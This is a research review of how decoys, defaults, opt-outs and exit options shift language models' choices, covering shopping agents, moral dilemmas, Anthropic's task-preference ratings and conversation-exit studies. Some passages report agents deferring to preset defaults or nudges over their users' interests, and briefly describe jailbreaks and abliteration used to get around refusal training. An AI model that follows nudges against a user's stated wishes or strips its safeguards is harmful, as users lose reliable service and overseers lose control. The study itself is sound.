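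In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between candidates for six jobs. For a nursing post, the target candidate had three years of experience in clinical decisions and six in patient care, while a competitor had six years in clinical decisions and three in patient care. The prompt described the two skills as equally important. A third candidate, the decoy, had two years in clinical decisions and five in patient care, so only the target had more experience than the decoy in both skills. Across all orders of the candidates, adding the decoy raised the share of choices that went to the target for every job in both models, except when GPT-4 was hiring a mechanical engineer. An effect appeared there too when the decoy had the same degree as the target.

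Varying the decoy gave further evidence that the models compared candidates as people do. A decoy who was worse than both other candidates had little influence. GPT-4 also showed signs of a compromise effect, in which a candidate was preferred more when the third applicant's record was so lopsided that the candidate now had the most balanced skills. In GPT-3.5, a decoy helped the target more when the two had the same gender, although gender was irrelevant to the job.

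Valkanova and Yordanov then tested a prompt with a warning that explained the decoy effect, gave an example and suggested how to avoid it. On average, the warning made no significant difference. In GPT-4, it weakened or reversed the effect for two of the jobs and slightly strengthened it for the others. Telling a model about a bias therefore can't reliably replace checking its choices with and without the decoy.

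These models are now several generations old. Both studies described the options mainly with numbers, and Itzhak and colleagues kept close to the original experiments. The results show that decoys can shift a language model's choices, but the size of the effect in current models, or with options described in prose, is still an open question.

Shopping agents, models that browse and buy for a user, routinely choose among more than two products. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) mostly used pairs of products but also ran a smaller check with 20 sets of three. In these sets, Claude Sonnet 4 was 73.9 percentage points more likely to choose a product if it had the highest rating, and 42.9 points more likely if it was the cheapest. The experiments with pairs had found the same broad influences. The third products were ordinary competitors instead of decoys, so this is evidence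 that a model's general preferences can carry over to larger sets, but not that the odds between two particular products stay the same when a third is added.

Companies that test decoys on simulated customers could also miss menu effects that occur in real ones, because a simulation may not share the weaknesses of the person it imitates. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built models of real people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then gave both the people and their "twins" 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was only 0.20, and the twins tended to be too rational.

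### Moral dilemmas with two more answers

The experiments described so far usually added an option that nobody had much reason to choose. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added options that were meant to be attractive. They started with 307 dilemmas that each had two possible actions, some based on film plots and others about decisions facing an AI system. To each dilemma they added a compromise, which keeps something from both sides, and a reframed option, which changes what the conflict is about. For instance, if a doctor must either report a colleague's mistake or stay loyal, a compromise might be to report it without naming the colleague, and a reframed option might be to help the colleague report it.

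Fifteen models and a group of people answered dilemmas with two options and with four. For each dilemma, the team used the most common answer among five people and each model's most common answer across five wordings of the prompt. With four options, people chose the compromise in 36% of dilemmas and the reframed option in 25%. The models' averages were similar, at 38% and 22%.

The prompt may have encouraged these choices. It included instructions to consider whether each option was ethical, was feasible and helped resolve the conflict, and the last criterion favors a compromise. When the team used a neutral prompt with 12 of the models, all 12 chose the added options less often. The drop ranged from about 1 percentage point in Gemini 2.5 Flash to 13 in Llama 4.

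The similar averages also hide a large difference. People had written the added options for 164 of the dilemmas, and GPT-5 had written them for the other 143. The share of dilemmas in which each group chose an added option depended on the author:

| Who chose | Written by people | Written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 90.2% |
| Other closed models | 45.4% | 86.1% |
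| Open models | 34.5% | 75.1% |
| All 15 models | 41.0% | 82.0% |

The two authors wrote options for different dilemmas, so the gap could come from the dilemmas, or from how specific or workable the suggestions were, rather than from models preferring options written by a model. But if GPT-5's dilemmas simply had better alternatives, people should have chosen them more often too, and they hardly did. Whatever caused the gap must have affected the models much more than the people.

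The gap was even larger in Qwen 3.5 122B and Gemini 2.5 Flash than in GPT-5, so it cannot be explained only by GPT-5 recognizing its own writing. Models from different companies might prefer the same style, although Claude Sonnet 4.5's gap was only 14 points. A better test could use existing materials, because Choi and colleagues also had 13 models write alternatives for the 164 dilemmas with human suggestions, for a separate comparison of quality. Offering models the same dilemma once with the human suggestions and once with GPT-5's would remove the differences between dilemmas. Having GPT-5 reword the human suggestions without changing their substance would then separate the effect of style from that of content.

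Researchers often use a model to write the options in a preference study because it is cheap. If the gap is causal, the added options in such studies win partly because a model wrote them, and researchers might mistake this for a preference for compromise.

The longer menu also changed which values the models appeared to hold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled each option with up to three of 16 values, and the team compared the labels of the chosen options under both menus. In the dilemmas based on films, wisdom rose by about 6 percentage points among people and by 5 to 9 among the seven models the team compared in detail. Freedom fell by 4 to 8 points among those models but by less than 1 among people. In the dilemmas about AI systems, people's choices shifted toward freedom by 4.5 points, more than the choices of any of the seven models did.

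These results could occur without any change in a model's values. A compromise is likely to be labeled "wisdom", so a model whose ranking never changed would seem to value wisdom more once compromises were available. The two-option results depend just as much on the options offered, since they show only which values a model favors when it cannot have some of both. A ranking of values from either set of options describes choices among those options, and it may not predict what the model would do when it can think of a third course of action itself.

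For the same reason, the popularity of the added options is not evidence against a stable ranking. A model that ranks the compromise first, A second and B third will choose A when offered only A and B, and the compromise when offered all four options. But no single ranking allows a model to choose A from the two options and B from the four. These dilemmas could test stability if researchers counted such switches and subtracted those that also occur when the same menu is repeated. Some of the remaining switches could still be reasonable in the way Sen described, if an added option revealed something about the situation that made A look worse.

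## Experiments that mark one option as the default

If a chooser's ranking depends only on the options, changing which one is marked as the default should not change its choice. People's choices often do change, partly because they read a default as a recommendation. Experiments on language models have also found large default effects, but some of the defaults were well worth accepting.

### A basket chosen in advance

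Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, gave eight models a game that psychologists had designed for people. The player picks one of several baskets, each holding different numbers of various prizes. The player is told what each prize is worth, but the baskets' contents are hidden. Finding out how many of one prize a basket holds takes 2 points off the score. The final score is the value of everything in the chosen basket, minus these deductions. In half of the games, the player is first offered a default basket. Accepting it ends the game, while declining it lets the game continue as usual.

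The default was always the basket with the most prizes in total. Prize values added up to 30 points. If there were two prizes worth 15 points each, the default was certain to be worth the most, and looking further would only waste points. If one prize was worth 29 points and the other 1, the default could be a poor choice. For example, a default with 4 of the 29-point prize and 8 of the 1-point prize would be worth 124 points, while a basket with 6 and 1 would be worth 175.

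People ended up with a particular basket in 51% of games when it wasn't marked as the default and in 88% when it was. With the default marked, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku rose to 100%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 33% to 99%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached about 90%, close to the human figure. These rates include players who declined the default at first and later chose the same basket. Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted the default at the start only when its prompt included examples of games played by people, but it could still choose that basket later.

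The default raised people's average earnings from about 161 points to 175. Four of the models, including GPT-4o, each averaged exactly 179.5 points with the default, presumably because they accepted it every time. That is close to the 184 or so that optimal play would earn, and well above the 150 from random choice. The default helped weak players most. Without it, GPT-4o Mini earned only 143 points, less than random choice would, because it spent so many points on looking into baskets. High acceptance rates in this game are therefore poor evidence that models accept defaults without weighing them.

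In another of the team's experiments, the models' readiness to follow suggestions clearly lowered their scores. At the start of some games, the team suggested a basket chosen at random and revealed, for free, the largest number in it. People took the suggestion 37% of the time and earned about as much as they did without one. The models took it between 62% and 99% of the time, and all of them earned significantly less than people. GPT-4o had matched people without a suggestion, at 171 points, but earned less than 160 with one.

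All eight models are several generations old. The later published version, *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (2026), reports that frontier reasoning models partly resist such cues, though at a substantial cost, and that agents are still typically much more sensitive to them than people are. Cherep told PsyPost, in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, that differences in strategy were often larger than differences in results. A model that accepts every good default can match a careful player's score.

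### Two group games and four wordings

*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) tested seven models in two four-player games. In the resource game, each player takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared pool. The more the group takes, the less each token is worth, and everyone loses if the total exceeds 92. In the contribution game, each player starts with 50 units of money and gives between 0 and 30 to a common account. If the group gives at least 60, all players keep their private money. Otherwise, they lose 90% of it. Each model made a single decision without knowing what the others would do.

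The default was a line at the end of the prompt, such as "Your extraction this round: 26", followed by one of four sentences about the number. The model had to write a number either way, so keeping the default saved no effort. The team switched off reasoning in the GPT models and told all seven models to answer without explanation, so the results may not hold for models that reason before answering.

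The team read the probabilities of the answers directly and calculated the *net pull* of each default $d$:

$$\text{net pull} = P(d \text{ when } d \text{ is preset}) - P(d \text{ without a default})$$

Suppose a model takes 26 tokens 5% of the time without a default and 65% of the time when 26 is the default. The net pull is 0.60. If the model takes 18 tokens 70% of the time without a default and 95% of the time when 18 is the default, the net pull is 0.25, and it could not have been more than 0.30.

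The average net pull depended heavily on the sentence that followed the number:

| Sentence about the preset number | Resource game | Contribution game |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected, but you can change it | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Pre-filled, and you may keep it or choose another | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Shown by default, but select whatever you prefer | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Suggested by the system, but choose your preferred number | 0.70 | 0.32 |

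The default influenced choices least in both games when the prompt invited the model to select whatever it preferred. If models keep defaults because they read them as advice, an explicit suggestion should have a stronger effect than a neutral sentence. This was true in the resource game but not in the contribution game.

A number may also become more likely just because it appears in the prompt. Every sentence in the table except the first repeated the number, which could explain some of the stronger pulls. Repetition can't explain the weakest pull, because that sentence also repeated the number. A useful control would mention 26 in an irrelevant role, such as the participant's ID.

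The figures from Montero-Porras and colleagues show that both the wording and the model matter, a weaker claim than their conclusion that the wording matters more. Averaged over the four wordings, net pull in the resource game ranged from 0.32 in Llama 3.3 70B to 0.77 in GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemma 4 31B, a wider range than the one between wordings. In the contribution game, it ranged from zero in Gemma to about 0.6 in GPT-5.4 Mini. But Llama's net pull in the contribution game was 0.97 with the neutral sentence and zero with the most permissive one, so a test with only one wording can't establish how susceptible a model is to defaults.

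### A default with little to recommend it

A model may move to a preset number because it is a good answer that the model would otherwise have missed. In the resource game, the group does best if each player takes about 11 tokens. At about 18 tokens each, no player could gain by changing only their own choice. The team preset both numbers, along with 0, 23, 26 and 30. They included 26 because no standard analysis of the game supports choosing it, and the group would lose if all four players did. A move to 26 should therefore reflect the default itself rather than the number's merits.

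These are the probabilities of taking 26 tokens when it was preset, for the six models with complete results:

| Model | Pre-selected | Pre-filled | Select whatever you prefer | System suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 92% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27% | 88% | 50% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 33% | 86% | 71% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 62% | 99% | 49% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 27% | 90% | 0% | 90% |
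| Llama 3.3 70B | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Llama almost never chose 26. When 18 was preset, however, it chose 18 at least 99% of the time with every wording except the most permissive, with which it never chose 18. It seems to have followed defaults selectively. GPT-5.1, by contrast, chose 26 whatever the wording.

Choosing 26 is good but not conclusive evidence that a model is merely following the default. Under the game's payoff formula, 26 earns the most for a player who expects the other three to take 40 tokens in total, or about 13 each. People in an earlier experiment took about 14 each when there was no default. A model could therefore have a good reason to take 26, but that would not explain why Qwen's probability of taking 26 fell from 90% to zero when only the wording changed.

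### Shorter lists and first inclinations

In some versions, the models could answer only 0, 15 or 30. In both games, defaults had a weaker pull with these three answers than with the full menu of 31 numbers. Montero-Porras and colleagues suggest that defaults have less influence because each of the three answers has a clearer rationale. The difference may also partly reflect a lower ceiling on net pull. If a model had no initial leaning and followed every default, its average net pull would be 0.97 with 31 answers but only 0.67 with three. Most preference studies offer two or three options, so the results from the full menu may overstate the effect a default would have in those studies.

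The team also compared defaults that matched a model's usual choice with defaults that didn't. They defined the usual choice as the preset number the model chose most often without a default. On the full menu with the neutral sentence, defaults that matched it had an average net pull of 0.25 in both games, while defaults that didn't match averaged 0.58 in the resource game and 0.50 in the contribution game.

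Some gap is expected, because a default that agrees with the model has less probability left to gain. The definition of inclination also fails in some cases. GPT-5.4's supposed inclination in the resource game was to take 30 tokens, yet presetting 30 had a net pull of 0.95. This is possible only if the model took 30 at most 5% of the time without a default. Since it chose none of the other preset numbers more often, it must have chosen numbers outside the set at least 70% of the time. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether defaults overturn strong preferences.

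The models also don't seem more easily swayed than people in every case. In the earlier experiment, a default of 11 lowered people's average by 1.5 tokens and a default of 23 raised it by 5.4. The same defaults lowered the models' average by 5.5 tokens and raised it by 3.3. Relative to how far each group could move, the models moved much further than people toward the cooperative default and about as far toward the selfish one.

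### Agents in an online shop

Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, tested models that operate a web browser. They asked 3,600 agents, built on six models, to buy groceries for a dinner and choose which of two products they preferred in each of six categories, such as tomatoes or milk. For a third of the agents, the page opened with one product in each category already selected, and that product stayed in the basket unless the agent changed it.

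Half of these agents saw one product preselected, and the other half saw its rival preselected. Without a default effect, agents would choose the preselected product 50% of the time on average, whatever their tastes. They chose it about 92% of the time with reasoning off and 86% with high reasoning effort. Agents can't have kept the more popular product in each pair more than 100% of the time, so with reasoning off, they must have kept the less popular one at least 84% of the time on average.

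The effect of reasoning varied widely among the models:

| Model | Kept the default, no reasoning | Kept the default, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 89% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 99% |

Halimeh and colleagues tentatively suggest that reasoning weakens the default effect mainly in each company's larger model. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash fit this pattern, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly changed. Gemini's score of 48% shows that its default effect disappeared on average, but the agent was not necessarily following its own preferences, because an agent that always bought its favorite product and one that chose at random would both score about 50%.

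For another third of the agents, the page marked one product in each category as having the highest customer satisfaction. They chose the marked product 96% of the time without reasoning and 98% with reasoning. The team concludes that reasoning changes which kinds of influence agents respond to, rather than making them more robust. A simpler reading is that reasoning may have helped some agents tell a good reason for choosing a product from a poor one. It is sensible to buy the better rated of two similar cartons of milk, because a satisfaction rating is information about the product, while a preselected box gives no such information unless the agent takes it as a recommendation.

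The shopping task probably made agents more likely to keep the default, because the user had given no criteria and little depended on the choice. In a stricter test, the user would ask for lactose-free milk, but ordinary milk would be preselected. An agent that still kept the default would be ignoring what the user wanted.

### When doing nothing is the default

Sometimes the default is what will happen if nobody steps in. *Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by failing to act. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *OMIT the Action* that an earlier study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) used 13 pairs of dilemmas and found a stronger omission bias in language models than in people. Lee and colleagues built a larger test of 218 pairs.

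In one dilemma, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer. In the first version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is waiting for instructions, and the question is whether to tell the friend to go ahead. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether to stop the friend. A model that favors ending the deer's suffering should answer "yes" and then "no", while one that opposes killing it should answer "no" and then "yes". A model that answers "no" both times has favored inaction regardless of what happens to the deer.

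Eight models answered "no" to both questions in 30% of pairs on average, ranging from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. In each of three model families, the larger version did this less often than the smaller one. Among five additional models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" twice in 18% of pairs and GPT-4o in 6%. A model with a low rate can still judge inconsistently, since Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "yes" to both questions in 23% of pairs.

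These averages overstate how common the pattern is in moral dilemmas generally. Lee and colleagues had one model answer as five kinds of moral philosopher and kept only the dilemmas on which these characters consistently favored opposite outcomes. On a random sample of all the dilemmas they prepared, the eight models answered "no" twice in only about 17% of pairs.

The paired questions separate a preference for inaction from a preference for one outcome, but they don't separate it from a habit of answering "no", because "no" always means inaction. Two more questions would do so:

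| What the friend is doing | Question | Answer that means inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for instructions | Will you have your friend kill the deer? | No |
| About to kill the deer | Will you stop your friend? | No |
| Waiting for instructions | Will you leave the deer as it is? | Yes |
| About to kill the deer | Will you let your friend go ahead? | Yes |

A model that prefers inaction would answer "no" to the first two questions and "yes" to the other two, while a model that habitually answers "no" would do so for all four. Until researchers run such a test, omission bias is only one possible explanation for the results.

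Prompting for reasoning reduced double "no" answers when the reasoning came before any answer, but increased them when the model first had to give a tentative answer. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer cut the average rate of double "no" answers from 30% to 14%, although double "yes" answers rose from 6% to 14%. Asking the model to state a moral principle first cut double "no" answers to 21%. The rate rose to 40% when the model had to argue against its tentative answer, and to 57% when it had to imagine the situation with the default reversed after giving one. In the reversed-default condition, Llama 3.1 8B reached 96%, which looks more like a fixed answer than a considered preference for inaction.

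### Reading a preference through a default

Marking one option as the default could help measure how firmly a model prefers the other. A firm preference should persist despite the default, but a model that keeps whichever option is preset may be deferring to the prompt. Researchers can check for this by using the same wording on a pair where the model's preference is already clear. For example, GPT-4o reliably chose the car over 1,000 dollars when neither was preset. If it kept the 1,000 dollars when that was the default, its deference would be strong enough to override a clear preference. Researchers could then learn little about how weak its preference was from seeing it keep the default in a harder choice, such as the car against 3,000 dollars.

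None of these experiments systematically varied how strongly a model preferred one option when no option was the default. Lee and colleagues came closest. They found that models favored inaction more often in dilemmas where the simulated philosophers gave a wider range of answers, as would be expected if defaults matter most when a choice is hard. But a dilemma could reach the highest level of disagreement only if at least one philosopher answered "no" to both questions or "yes" to both, so their measure of difficulty partly selects dilemmas in which a model had already contradicted itself.

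A strong default can also make a strong preference look weak, even if the researcher presets each option equally often. Suppose a model picks the car 80% of the time without a default (odds of 4 to 1), and a default multiplies the odds of the preset option by 20. Presetting the car raises its share to 99%, and presetting the money lowers it to 17%, for an average of 58%. Averaging the log-odds instead gives the original 80%, but only if the default multiplies the odds of either option by the same factor. The researcher can check that by also asking the question with no default.

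## Tests and products that let a model leave

In the experiments with defaults, a model always had to give an answer or finish the task. Other designs let it decline the tasks offered (an opt-out) or end the conversation (an exit). An opt-out can provide the zero point that forced choices between two tasks lack.

### Doing nothing as the zero point

For the Claude Opus 4 system card, published in May 2025, Anthropic ranked the model's task preferences and included opt-outs among the tasks. It gave the model pairs of tasks and told it to complete whichever it preferred. The tasks varied in difficulty, topic, type and likely effect on the world. Some left the choice to the model, such as "Do anything you like", and some were opt-outs, such as "Do nothing" and "Discontinue this interaction". After 75 rounds of comparisons, Anthropic calculated an Elo rating for each task and set zero at the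 opt-outs' average rating.

Of the harmful tasks, 87.2% scored below zero, compared with 7.9% of the tasks that would do some good. About 90% of the good and neutral tasks combined scored above zero. Since few real requests are harmful, Anthropic concluded that most of what people ask Claude to do fits its preferences. The model also favored free-choice tasks and slightly favored easier ones, but had no consistent preference among topics.

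The share of tasks above zero does not show how strongly the model favors them. Under the standard Elo formula, a task rated $d$ points above an opt-out should beat it with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A task 400 points above zero should win 91% of the time and a task 10 points above it only 51%, yet both count toward the 90%. A task's rating also depends on all of its comparisons, not just those with an opt-out, so the zero point relies on the gaps between scores adding up, which they may not do.

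"Do nothing" is also a strange request for a model trained to be helpful. If that training makes the model reluctant to return an empty answer, almost any ordinary task will get a higher rating than the opt-outs. The 90% would then partly reflect that reluctance. Averaging the opt-outs also hides the fact that a model that does nothing still has to deal with the next message, while one that ends the interaction does not.

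A small follow-up in March 2026 tested how stable such ratings are. It used the five highest-rated and five lowest-rated tasks that Anthropic had published, along with "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were asked which of two tasks they wanted to work on, but did not have to do it. They answered either in free text or in a structured format that accepted only one of the two tasks as an answer. Scores were computed from these choices with a Bradley–Terry model, with "Do nothing" set to zero.

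Each task's score had the same sign in both models and both formats. The sizes of the scores differed between formats, sometimes by more than chance could explain. In free text, both models often refused to choose between two disliked tasks, which left few comparisons for ranking them. The structured format supplied the missing comparisons by forcing a choice, but these choices might only reflect GPT-4o's habit of answering "A" in close cases.

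The agreement about which tasks beat doing nothing is encouraging, but the test was easy because the ten tasks came from the extremes of Opus 4's ranking. They included designing a whimsical deep-sea creature and engineering a lethal virus. Tasks near zero would be more likely to produce disagreement.

A second experiment, which used only the structured format, offered sequences of two tasks. A sequence's score roughly followed the sum of its tasks' scores, but the opt-out broke this pattern in Claude Haiku 4.5. Doing nothing scored below many single tasks but above sequences of those same tasks. If each task is worth more than doing nothing, doing both should be too. One possible explanation is that the second task adds more effort than value, just as a person might rather read one report than sit idle, but rather sit idle than read two. If so, a positive score applies only to a request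 of that size, and a long coding session could score below zero even if each of its steps would score above it.

### Better comparisons without a zero

Anthropic's 2026 system cards use a larger and more realistic set of tasks, but their descriptions of the method include no opt-outs:

| Model | Tasks | Scoring | Zero point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Synthetic tasks | Elo ratings after 75 rounds | Average of the opt-outs |
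| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 3,600, most of them based on real usage | Elo ratings after 50 rounds, compared with traits such as difficulty | None described |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 3,600, plus families of tasks that differ in one trait | Elo ratings after 50 rounds, and win rates against fixed reference tasks | None described |

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had a language model score every task on seven traits and calculated how closely each trait tracked the ratings. Mythos Preview favored difficult tasks more than any earlier model in the comparison, whereas Opus 4 had slightly favored easy ones. The change of tasks could explain some of that reversal. In the new set, difficulty correlated with novelty (0.76) and complexity (0.83), so the model might have been choosing tasks for their novelty rather than their difficulty.

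For the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic addressed this problem by writing families of tasks that differed in only one trait and measuring how often models preferred each version to tasks from a fixed reference set. Mythos 5 preferred the tasks more often as they became more difficult, except at the hardest level, and this overall trend was the strongest of any model tested. Novelty alone is therefore unlikely to explain the preference for difficulty. All the models also favored slightly warm requests over both insulting and flattering ones.

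Mythos Preview's ratings stayed fairly consistent when Anthropic reworded the question. They correlated at 0.73 to 0.89 with ratings from other wordings, including one that asked which task seemed most enjoyable, but at only 0.48 when the question asked which task was most helpful. The model was therefore not simply choosing the task it judged most useful. In one case, it chose to develop an art installation about an animal's senses over a low-cost water filter, while acknowledging that the filter was more useful.

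The same card includes an outside assessment by Eleos AI Research, a group that studies AI welfare. Eleos tested two earlier versions of Mythos Preview and found that, among harmless tasks, the model's stated preferences only weakly predicted its choices. The model tended to say that it preferred creative and complex tasks, but it did not choose them over concrete and simple ones. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that the model's choices favored difficult tasks. Differences in the model versions and tasks tested may explain some of the conflict.

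The newer method shows more clearly which features of a task attract a model, but it can't show whether the model would rather do a task than do nothing. A model whose win rate rises steeply with difficulty might prefer even the easiest version to doing nothing, or only the hardest. Adding "Do nothing" to the reference tasks would restore this information with little extra effort. Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that its welfare assessment "contained few surprises".

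### Three ways to offer an exit

An opt-out in a list of tasks is still an answer to the researcher's question. Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, studied whether models would leave a conversation that was already under way. They offered the exit in three formats:

| Format | To leave | To stay |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Call a tool for switching to a new conversation | No action needed |
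| Phrase | Write "SWITCHCONVERSATION" | No action needed |
| Inserted question | Choose the "leave" symbol | Choose the "continue" symbol |

The model's instructions included the tool and the phrase from the start. The researchers asked the question after a reply, in a temporary message that they removed before the conversation continued. The message announced a "well-being check" and mentioned feeling disrespected, upset or uncomfortable as reasons to leave. In all three formats, the researchers told the model that its choice would not affect the current conversation.

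Staying is the default when the model can leave by calling a tool or writing a phrase, while an inserted question makes it choose every time. The question also suggests reasons for leaving that the other two formats don't mention. A difference in exit rates between formats could therefore come from the default, the suggested reasons or the format itself.

Ensign and colleagues estimated how often models would leave ordinary conversations, using real exchanges between people and chatbots from two public collections, WildChat and ShareGPT. Three open models, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 7B and GLM-4 32B, replied to every user message, with the earlier messages as context. The models left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model, the format and the collection.

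Ensign and colleagues then found two reasons to think these rates were too high. One is that the earlier replies in each conversation came from a different chatbot, which seems to make models more likely to leave. When the researchers put a reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 before the inserted question, exit rates rose by up to a factor of about four. GPT-4 often gave the same one-line refusal, which may have prompted other models to leave. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies were varied and had a similar effect, so the researchers have no good explanation for the increase.

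The inserted question also produced false exits. If a user had been asking for translations, for example, Qwen sometimes treated the question as the next text to translate. If a user had asked for a summary but forgotten to attach the document, Qwen sometimes mistook the question for the document. These mistakes made up 1,852 of Qwen's 8,319 exits on WildChat, or 22%. Asking Qwen to confirm that it wanted to leave caught only three of them, or 166 when Qwen reasoned first.

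Correcting for both problems lowers the range to between 0.06% and 7%. These figures are closer to low estimates than best guesses, because they assume that replies written by another model always have their largest effect, and they apply Qwen's rate of false exits to other models and formats. Even after the correction, the highest rate is more than 100 times the lowest, so no single rate describes how often language models leave.

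### Order, wording and a benchmark of hard cases

The order of the two answers to the inserted question could greatly change how often a model chose to leave. The most extreme case was Hermes 3 Llama 3.2 3B, a small model tested on 59 prompts that gave it no obvious reason to leave. It chose to leave 59% of the time when "leave" came first and 11% when "continue" came first. Most models didn't leave so indiscriminately, and neither did a larger Hermes model with the same extra training.

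The position Claude 3.5 Haiku favored depended on the prompt. Qwen2.5 7B favored the other position when the question asked only whether it would prefer a new conversation, without mentioning bad feelings. Subtracting a fixed amount would therefore not correct for the order of the options.

The three formats also differed in which prompts led a model to leave. This is a more serious problem than a difference in rates, because a measure that is too high everywhere can still rank situations correctly. Rewording a format mostly changed the exit rate without changing the kinds of prompt that triggered exits. But when the researchers moved the inserted question's text into the model's instructions, the pattern of exits matched none of the original three. They compare this to the inconsistency of human preferences and consider the cause unresolved.

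To compare more models, the team built BailBench, a set of 1,630 single messages based on the situations that had led Qwen to leave, including insults, disgusting subjects, attempts to swap roles with the assistant and claims that the model had made a mistake. The median exit rate was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open models. Because 1,460 of the messages were harmful requests, these figures are a poor guide to ordinary use. The set also leaves out persistent abuse, which takes more than one message.

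Some exits had little to do with disliking the conversation. Qwen sometimes left after a user correctly pointed out an error, and its stated reason was that it could no longer be trusted to give accurate information. Models' explanations of their own behavior are often unreliable, but if this one is right, the exit was meant to protect the user, and it would be a mistake to count it as an aversion to being corrected.

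### Leaving and refusing

Ensign and colleagues argue that exits are distinct from refusals. They estimate that 0% to 13% of the real conversations contained an exit but no refusal, depending on the model and format. The distinction matters because if models left only when they would have refused anyway, exits would add nothing to what researchers could learn from refusals.

The estimate of exits without a refusal assumes that leaving and refusing are independent. A model that takes the exit may write nothing else, so nobody can see whether it would have refused. The researchers therefore ran each prompt without an exit, measured how often the model complied, and multiplied that share by its exit rate. If a model refuses a request half the time and leaves half the time, the formula gives 25%, but the correct figure would be zero if the model left only in the runs in which it would otherwise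 have refused.

This error shrinks as refusals become rarer, which makes the results with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) more convincing. On BailBench, the estimated rate of exits without a refusal was 0% to 2% for Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B under normal conditions, and as high as 34% with a jailbreak. Some of the jailbreaks reduced refusals, but the models left more often. The models may have been reacting to the jailbreak itself, since jailbreaks also led models to leave real conversations. Even so, when a model complies with a request but chooses to leave, that choice provides information that its compliance alone would not.

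*Abliteration*, which edits a model's internals to remove its tendency to refuse, gave more mixed results. It raised the rate of exits without a refusal in Qwen3 8B from 3% to as much as 31%, but only in some formats. With the inserted question, exits became rarer in two of the three edited versions. Across a wide range of models, refusal rates on BailBench did not clearly predict exit rates, but the statistical tests did not rule out a relationship.

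Models can also refuse a request without leaving the conversation. When a user asked for help covering up evidence after planting a bomb in a crowded building, a model refused but stayed because it might still talk the user out of it. A model with a low exit rate in such cases may still object to the requests.

### Exits that end the conversation

Using the exits in *The LLM Has Left The Chat* had no effect, and some models seemed to notice. Qwen3 8B reasoned that the offer to leave was just a check. Qwen2.5 7B sometimes called the exit tool repeatedly, in one conversation 13 times before writing the story the user had asked for.

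For the Opus 4 card, Anthropic tested a working exit with simulated users. Another Claude model played 850 users in 18 categories, with troubling behavior overrepresented, and Opus 4 could end the conversation at any time. Opus 4 left early most often when users asked for harmful content, sexual content or help violating someone's privacy. It seldom left conversations about coding, legal advice or explaining concepts. This matches the task ratings, in which harmful tasks scored below doing nothing.

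The agreement between the two designs is useful because they have different weaknesses. A model might choose an ordinary task over "Do nothing" only because it dislikes giving an empty answer, but that would not explain why it stays in a coding conversation it is free to end. The same training against helping with harm could still have produced both results. They support the claim that the aversion is consistent, but leave open whether it matters to the model in any further sense.

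Products had let models leave conversations before. Microsoft's Bing Chat could end a conversation because an automatic filter intervened or because its instructions reportedly told it to stop when a user became confrontational. Users complained that it left too often. Auren, a companion app built on Claude, lets the model block a user for as long as it chooses, or permanently after serious abuse. The length of a block might therefore indicate how strongly the model objects.

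In August 2025 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could end conversations in rare cases, using a tool that prevents further messages. According to Ensign and colleagues, Opus 4's instructions in mid-2025 allowed this only as a last resort, after many attempts to redirect the conversation and an explicit warning to the user. The instructions prohibited using the tool when someone might be at risk of suicide, self-harm or violence. A user who asked Claude to end the conversation first had to confirm that they understood this was permanent.

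Each of these conditions removes exits the model might otherwise have chosen. Suppose one model would leave 50 of 1,000 conversations without these conditions. It stays in ten because the user may be at risk and in another 30 because the user changes course after a redirection or a warning, so it ends only ten. A second model that would leave only 12 without the conditions might also end ten. The usage figures would be the same, even though the first model would leave about four times as often if the conditions were removed.

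The types of conversation a model leaves are no more reliable as evidence of its preferences. A model that follows a rule against leaving conversations about suicide will stay in them whether or not it wants to leave. Bing Chat's exits have the opposite problem, because it was instructed to leave. In both products, the number of exits partly measures how well the model follows instructions.

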